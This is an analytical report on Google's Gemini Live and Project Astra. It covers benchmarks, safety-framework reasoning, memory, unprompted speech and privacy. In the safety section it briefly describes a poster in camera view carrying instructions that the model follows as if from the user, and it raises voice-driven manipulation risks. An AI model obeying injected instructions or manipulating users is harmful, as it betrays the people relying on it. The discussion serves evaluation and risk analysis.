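| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 984 | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1,062 | 0.81 s |
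| Phonic 1.1, high | 99.5% | – | 82.8% | 93.0% | 1,051 | 0.80 s |

Gemini 4 Live is by far the fastest of these models and scores near the top on most tests. Phonic 1.1 is slower but scores higher on every other measure except Full Duplex Bench, for which it has no score. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 is less exact because Artificial Analysis gave that model extra instructions on τ-Voice and used a different setting for the simulated caller.

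Gemini 3.8 Live completes almost 95% of the Arena's errands but less than a third of the τ-Voice tasks, most likely because the errands are easier. A business with simple calls could reasonably prefer this model, which is also cheaper, at $0.84 per hour of incoming audio compared with $4.15 for Gemini 4 Live.

Artificial Analysis found in August that people generally preferred faster models. Gemini 4 Live doesn't fit this pattern so far, as its preference score is 114 points below the slower 3.8 Live's. However, it had been out for only a few days, and these scores can change. Extended Thinking's score fell from 966 in mid-November, when Artificial Analysis had fewer models to compare, to 927 in early December.

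Google reports that Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on what McNeal calls "Tau Voice V2", about 14% better than the previous model. Artificial Analysis reports 75.0%. Its December leaderboard also uses the heading "τ-Voice 2.0", but the older models have the same scores as in November, when the heading had no version number. The two figures for Gemini 4 Live may therefore come from different versions of the test, so the gap doesn't prove that Google exaggerated.

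The ComplexFuncBench result also comes from Google. Scale AI ran Audio MultiChallenge, and Artificial Analysis measured everything in the table. However, Artificial Analysis works with Google DeepMind, and the two launched a benchmark for work on complex visual files in November 2026.

### The missing camera tests

All of these tests measure only how the models handle audio, so a Live model that could not see would get the same scores, even though the camera made Project Astra's first demonstration interesting. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page advertises the models' ability to understand visual input but gives no score for it.

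A Live model receives at most one frame a second, often from a moving phone, and has to answer almost immediately, so tests on photographs or uploaded video wouldn't show how well it performs in live use. For a fair test, evaluators might stream footage of people repairing bicycles or reading gauges in bad light, and ask questions when they would naturally arise. They would need to count confident wrong answers separately from requests to move the camera closer, because a wrong answer could get someone hurt, while moving the camera is only a minor inconvenience.

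### Safety testing

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

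Google DeepMind based its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning. In those tests, 3.1 Pro reached none of the thresholds. Google DeepMind judged Flash Live to be less capable than 3.1 Pro and concluded that Flash Live was unlikely to reach any of them either.

That argument is fairly strong for most of these dangers. Planning a serious cyberattack takes long and accurate reasoning, and if the stronger model can't do enough of it, a weaker related model probably can't either, whether it responds in text or speech. But the argument holds only if Flash Live is weaker at the relevant skills, and the card doesn't compare the two models on those skills.

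The argument is weakest for manipulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers in writing, while Flash Live hears the user's voice and replies aloud, within a second at its fastest setting. The same words may well be more persuasive from a warm voice that responds to hesitation, and a test of written persuasion can't measure how much trust the voice adds. The Arena results give some reason for concern, since the model people liked best failed a quarter of its tasks.

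Many ordinary risks of live voice and video fall below the framework's thresholds. The assistant might misread a label through a shaky camera and tell someone that a dangerous wire is safe to touch. A poster in view might contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them. Streaming speech also leaves less time to catch a bad answer.

Google DeepMind's model card for Flash Live lists automated tests, human evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, but gives no results from them. The company's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which covers a general-purpose model, does give some results. It reports that the model met the launch requirements for child safety and did as well as or better than its predecessor on content safety.

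Google DeepMind's later card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), improves on the argument. It again starts from more capable models, this time Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but adds that the company's assessments of the audio models themselves found no meaningful new capabilities relevant to the thresholds. That addresses the possibility that sound brings new dangers, though the card doesn't describe the assessments. Translating and transcribing also give a model much less opportunity to manipulate people than open conversation does.

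Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a separate card for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated on 24 September 2026, which covers 3.8 Live and Extended Thinking. The Live models are improving quickly, so the comparison with a tested model needs to be redone at each such release. Gemini 3.1 Pro can't speak, so no test of it could show how useful Gemini 4 Live's voice copying would be to someone impersonating a relative on the phone.

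## What the assistant remembers, and when it speaks or acts unasked

In 2024 Hassabis wanted a proactive assistant that remembers what it sees and hears. Memory and proactivity each cover several abilities, and Google has released only some of them.

"Memory" can mean what the assistant recalls from the current conversation (session memory) or what it keeps between conversations (lasting memory). People also use the word when the assistant looks something up in their email or photos. Strictly speaking, that is access to records rather than memory, but users may not notice the difference.

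### From thirty seconds to ten minutes

The version of Astra that Google showed in May 2024 could remember only 30 seconds at a time, Engadget reported a year later. The glasses in the video had therefore probably been out of view for less than 30 seconds when the user asked about them.

By December 2024 session memory had grown to ten minutes. The marketing news site PPC Land summarised an account by research director Greg Wayne, in which the prototype took in about one frame a second and kept the latest 600 or so, along with the sound. Today's Live models usually use 258 tokens per frame, and 600 frames at that rate would overflow their context window, so the prototype probably had a larger window or stored images more compactly.

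Astra also had a lasting memory by then. A second system summarised useful information between sessions and built up a record of the user's preferences. If a user deleted something, the system rebuilt all the information it held about that person. This is more thorough than erasing one recording, because a summary can preserve a detail after its source is deleted.

### What Gemini Live keeps and what it can read

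Gemini Live gained memory of past chats on 26 August 2026, twenty months after Wayne's account. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, suggested asking for "the recipe we talked about yesterday". The news site 9to5Google said the change brought Live into line with Gemini's text chats.

The same update added Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini Live draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. For example, it might find the name of a restaurant the user visited in New York last summer, even if the user had never mentioned it to Gemini. The technology site Thurrott reported that Google offered this to Gemini Live users worldwide. Users have to turn on both memory and the connected apps in the settings, according to *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026).

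Google stores far more than Gemini appears to remember. When the Keep activity setting is on, Google saves transcripts, audio, camera video and shared screens from Live conversations, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It deletes them after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. When the setting is off, Google keeps new conversations for 72 hours.

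Gemini uses saved chats to produce what Google calls "personalised insights". Users can ask "What do you know about me?" to see a summary, which they can correct or delete. Google's examples of memory all involve things the user said or things in a connected app, so Gemini may well store a video of the user's hallway for a year and a half without ever using it to find anything there.

### Where did I leave my glasses?

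Suppose someone puts their glasses on the piano during a Gemini Live session with the camera on. If they ask a minute later where the glasses are, session memory should be enough to answer, provided the glasses appeared in at least one frame and the session is still open.

After an hour, session memory is unlikely to help someone find their glasses. Even if the session is still running, the developer version's default compression keeps only the last few minutes in detail, and the consumer app probably has a similar limit. Lasting memory could help if the person had said "I'm leaving my glasses on the piano", because the remark would be in the transcript. If they put the glasses down without saying anything, Gemini probably has no record of where they are.

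A week later the transcript may still exist, but people move their glasses several times a day, so the location it gives could easily be out of date. Gemini might do better by inferring the location from the user's accounts, which could contain a photo from last night's dinner showing the glasses on the table, or an email from a restaurant saying it had found them.

Keeping the video would help an assistant remember where objects were. In *Persistent Memory for Real-World Egocentric Streaming Video Assistants*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four-option multiple-choice questions to test memory across separate sessions of first-person video, some of them days apart. On the questions about where objects were, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model rather than a Live model, scored 72% when it could replay the earlier video and 51% when it had only text summaries.

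But stored video took up about 3 GiB per hour, roughly a million times as much as the summaries. Someone who wore camera glasses for ten hours a day would produce about 30 GiB daily. Replaying video is also slow. Another model in the study, Qwen3.8-27B, took 31 seconds to begin an answer from video and 8 seconds from summaries, both too long for comfortable conversation.

The assistant also needs to recognise when it lacks the evidence to answer. Huang and colleagues gave models access to only the two most recent sessions and added "insufficient evidence" as a fifth answer option. When those sessions contained the necessary evidence, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 85% of questions correctly. When they didn't, it chose "insufficient evidence" only 59% of the time. For a person looking for their glasses, a confident wrong answer is worse than "I don't know" because it sends them to the wrong room.

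### Staying silent

"Proactivity" also has several meanings. An assistant might judge whether a remark is meant for it, volunteer a comment during a session, or keep working between sessions.

Google's "proactive audio" is a developer setting that mostly makes the assistant speak less. Suppose two people are cooking with a Live session open, and one asks the other, "Is that done?" A system that relies on detecting silence would answer the question. Google Cloud says that with proactive audio on, the model responds only to speech directed at the device. It offered the setting as a preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio.

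It is hard for an assistant to tell when someone is speaking to it, because people often don't name the person they are addressing. "How much salt?" could be a question for the cook or for the assistant. Google DeepMind advertises that Astra ignores background conversation, but gives no error rate. In Wayne's account from December 2024, the prototype still had trouble with noisy places and with telling speakers apart.

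### Speaking up

Wayne once described Astra as "like a little parrot on your shoulder", a phrase that appears in Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra*. At that point, in December 2024, Astra talked mainly when spoken to, and Google DeepMind still planned to build unprompted help.

Five months later he told Pierce that Astra could "choose when to talk based on events it sees". It might point out a mistake in someone's homework before they finish. It might remind a person who is fasting to eat before their permitted hours end, or ask whether they should be eating now. Hassabis called this skill "reading the room" and said it was even harder to teach a computer than people imagine. He said that if an assistant kept speaking when nobody wanted it to, "no one would use it".

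An assistant that decides once a second whether to speak makes 36,000 decisions in a ten-hour day. If it wrongly speaks in 0.1% of them, it interrupts its user 36 times. If there are also ten moments when a remark would be welcome, and it speaks at all of them, 36 of its 46 remarks, or 78%, are still unwanted. To interrupt needlessly only once a day, it would have to stay silent 99.997% of the times it should.

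This calculation overstates the problem a little, because errors in neighbouring seconds are not independent. An assistant that mistakes a coat on a hook for a visitor might be wrong for a minute, and a rule against repeating itself would reduce those sixty errors to one interruption. But caution alone would not solve the problem, because the assistant would then miss more of the moments that matter.

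Recent studies have found both kinds of failure. In *BLIP-Live*, Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned the software around a video model in two ways. They tuned one version for a score that rewarded good, timely replies but did not penalize surplus ones. On first-person video, that version spoke 48 times for every reply needed, and fewer than 2% of its replies were useful.

The other version was optimised for a score that also penalised needless replies. It spoke slightly less often than it should have, and about a third of its replies were useful. Human raters preferred it 97% to 3% on the first-person videos. The study had only ten raters and 20 samples, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The version people disliked did much better on the score that ignored needless replies, 67 against 38, so a company that optimised for that score could make its assistant more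 annoying while believing it was improving it.

*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that had to decide every second whether to speak. A correct reply earns less credit the further it is from the right moment. One that comes ten seconds late earns about 61% of the credit, and repeating it lowers the credit further. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 46.6 out of 100, but only 29.9 on videos of people making scripted mistakes in tasks such as packing or finding their way.

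General-purpose models in that test tended to talk too much, while those trained to volunteer remarks were often too quiet. One of the latter, MMDuet2, gave no warning during the critical period in any of the car-accident videos. *OmniPro* (2026), a benchmark of unprompted replies to video with sound, found that models kept on average only 37% of their early performance when the moment to speak came later in a video. Its clips averaged about three minutes, far shorter than a full day.

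For most of a real day, an assistant also has nothing worth mentioning. *InteractionBench* (2026) includes whole videos in which the right response is silence, which none of the earlier streaming question-answering benchmarks it surveyed do. Scores on those earlier benchmarks may therefore understate how often models would speak unnecessarily in everyday use.

One such test, in *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026), included Gemini Live. Kim used 170 recordings of people doing practical tasks while a human instructor talked them through, making about 12 remarks per session. Kim found that existing systems, including Gemini Live with the 2.5 native-audio model, rarely made well-timed, meaningful remarks unprompted. Google designed Gemini Live mainly to answer its user, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could learn to judge a good moment to speak.

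An assistant can give unprompted help much more easily when the user says in advance what to look for. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 75 out of 100 when it had to watch for a condition the user had set earlier in the session. It scored below 30 when it had to work out for itself that past experience was relevant and offer help. "Tell me when the water boils" therefore looks much closer to a usable product than "help me when I need it". The alert would still count as proactive, since the user doesn't ask again when the water boils.

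Only selected testers have heard Astra speak unprompted, and the public evidence that it does so consists of Google's own descriptions and what its staff told a reporter. The "proactive video" feature of Gemini 4 Live is still available only to developers.

### Working between conversations

Google has gone further with work the assistant does in the background. Since August 2026, Gemini Live has been able to read out a Daily Brief, a summary of the day drawn mainly from Gmail and Calendar. Subscribers to Google AI Plus or a higher plan can get it in the United States. The user still has to ask, "What's my daily brief?", so the feature is proactive mainly in choosing what to include.

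Gemini Spark handles longer jobs. Joshi gives the example of someone making coffee who asks Gemini to find event invitations in their email and create family calendar entries with driving times. Gemini Live passes the job to Spark, which does it in the background. Spark can also run scheduled jobs for days or weeks, such as keeping a weekly meal plan up to date. It requires Google AI Pro or a higher plan, and its integration with Live was also limited to paying users in the United States. By late October Google had renamed Spark "Tasks in Gemini".

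In both cases the user sets the goal, which makes the work easier than judging when to speak. The main danger is now a mistake in the task, which can do more damage than a badly timed remark. A misread date, for example, could send the whole family to the wrong place on Saturday. In its announcement, Google reported that 63% of users talk to Gemini aloud, but gave no figure for how often Spark completes its tasks correctly.

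### People who never agreed to take part

Google DeepMind had considered many of these problems before it showed Astra. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), most of whose authors worked at Google, examined assistants that plan and carry out actions for a user. In May 2025 Google wrote that this research "continues to inform" its work. Some of the paper's recommendations are specific enough to compare with the products.

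One recommendation is that developers should design assistants with non-users in mind as well as users, because a camera assistant affects anyone who walks into view. In the Gemini app, Google addresses this mainly by telling users to get permission before recording people in a Live chat. That is reasonable with a friend at home, but users won't ask everyone in a train carriage.

The glasses have stronger protection. In the trial that Brown described, Gemini used the camera only after an explicit instruction. *Google knows AI glasses won't take off without trust* (Bhatia, 2026) also reported that Google was building protections against tampering into Android XR, the glasses' software. These matter because a safeguard that the wearer can disable does little for anyone else. *Google's XR product chief addresses the privacy backlash*, a Tom's Guide interview from the same day in July, drew a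 comparison with Google Glass, the company's earlier camera glasses.

However, the unprompted help Wayne described requires an assistant that is always watching. Google could reduce the conflict with privacy by processing images on the device and deleting them immediately, but bystanders would have to trust Google to do so. For now, the design of the glasses favours privacy over unprompted help, which seems the right choice while unprompted remarks are so unreliable.

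### Who else sees the conversation

Users also have reason to worry about their own privacy. When the Keep activity setting is on, Google uses transcripts of Live conversations to improve its services, including by training AI models. By default, it doesn't use the audio, video or shared screens for this. Human reviewers read a sample of chats, which Google disconnects from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show ads.

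Google advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is harder to follow when talking than when typing, and harder still when using a camera, which may pick up a bank letter on the table before the user notices it.

Turning off the Keep activity setting stops Google from training on future chats unless the user sends feedback, but people may still review those chats for safety. It also disconnects Gmail and other Workspace apps and makes background tasks unavailable. So anyone who wants Gemini to read their email has to let Google save their ordinary chats and train on the transcripts, though Google could offer these as separate choices.

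### Dependence and mistaken guesses

Gabriel and colleagues also recommend that relationships with assistants preserve people's autonomy and not rest on "material dependence". The editable memory summary helps with autonomy because users can correct an error before Gemini acts on it. Google also lets people export their data and import chats from other AI services, which should make it easier to leave.

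Over-reliance is harder to prevent with a setting. Wayne suggested that Astra could support people with memory difficulties, who might benefit more than anyone from an assistant that can tell them where they left their glasses. They may also be the least able to notice when it is wrong. Google warns people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice, but a warning does little for someone who can't remember whether they took their pills and gets a confident answer from the assistant.

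The report warns that greater autonomy brings more accidents from misinterpreted instructions. Google's privacy notice gives unexpected purchases and sharing data with third parties as examples of mistakes Gemini can make, and tells users to supervise its tasks closely. When Gemini asks for permission to act, users can choose "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow". When Gemini calls a business on a Pixel phone, it first confirms what information it plans to share.

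These controls are useful, especially for a single purchase or call. But a job that runs for weeks in the background is much less useful if the user has to supervise it closely, and people who tire of approving each step may choose "Always allow". A better design would let routine, reversible actions go ahead but require fresh approval for anything that spends money or shares private information, even if the user had previously chosen "Always allow".

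A further recommendation is to test how people and assistants interact, not just the model. For Gemini Live, Google could measure how often users accept a wrong answer about where something is, or approve a purchase they didn't intend. For Astra, it could report how many unprompted remarks testers hear in a day and how many of those they would rather not have heard.
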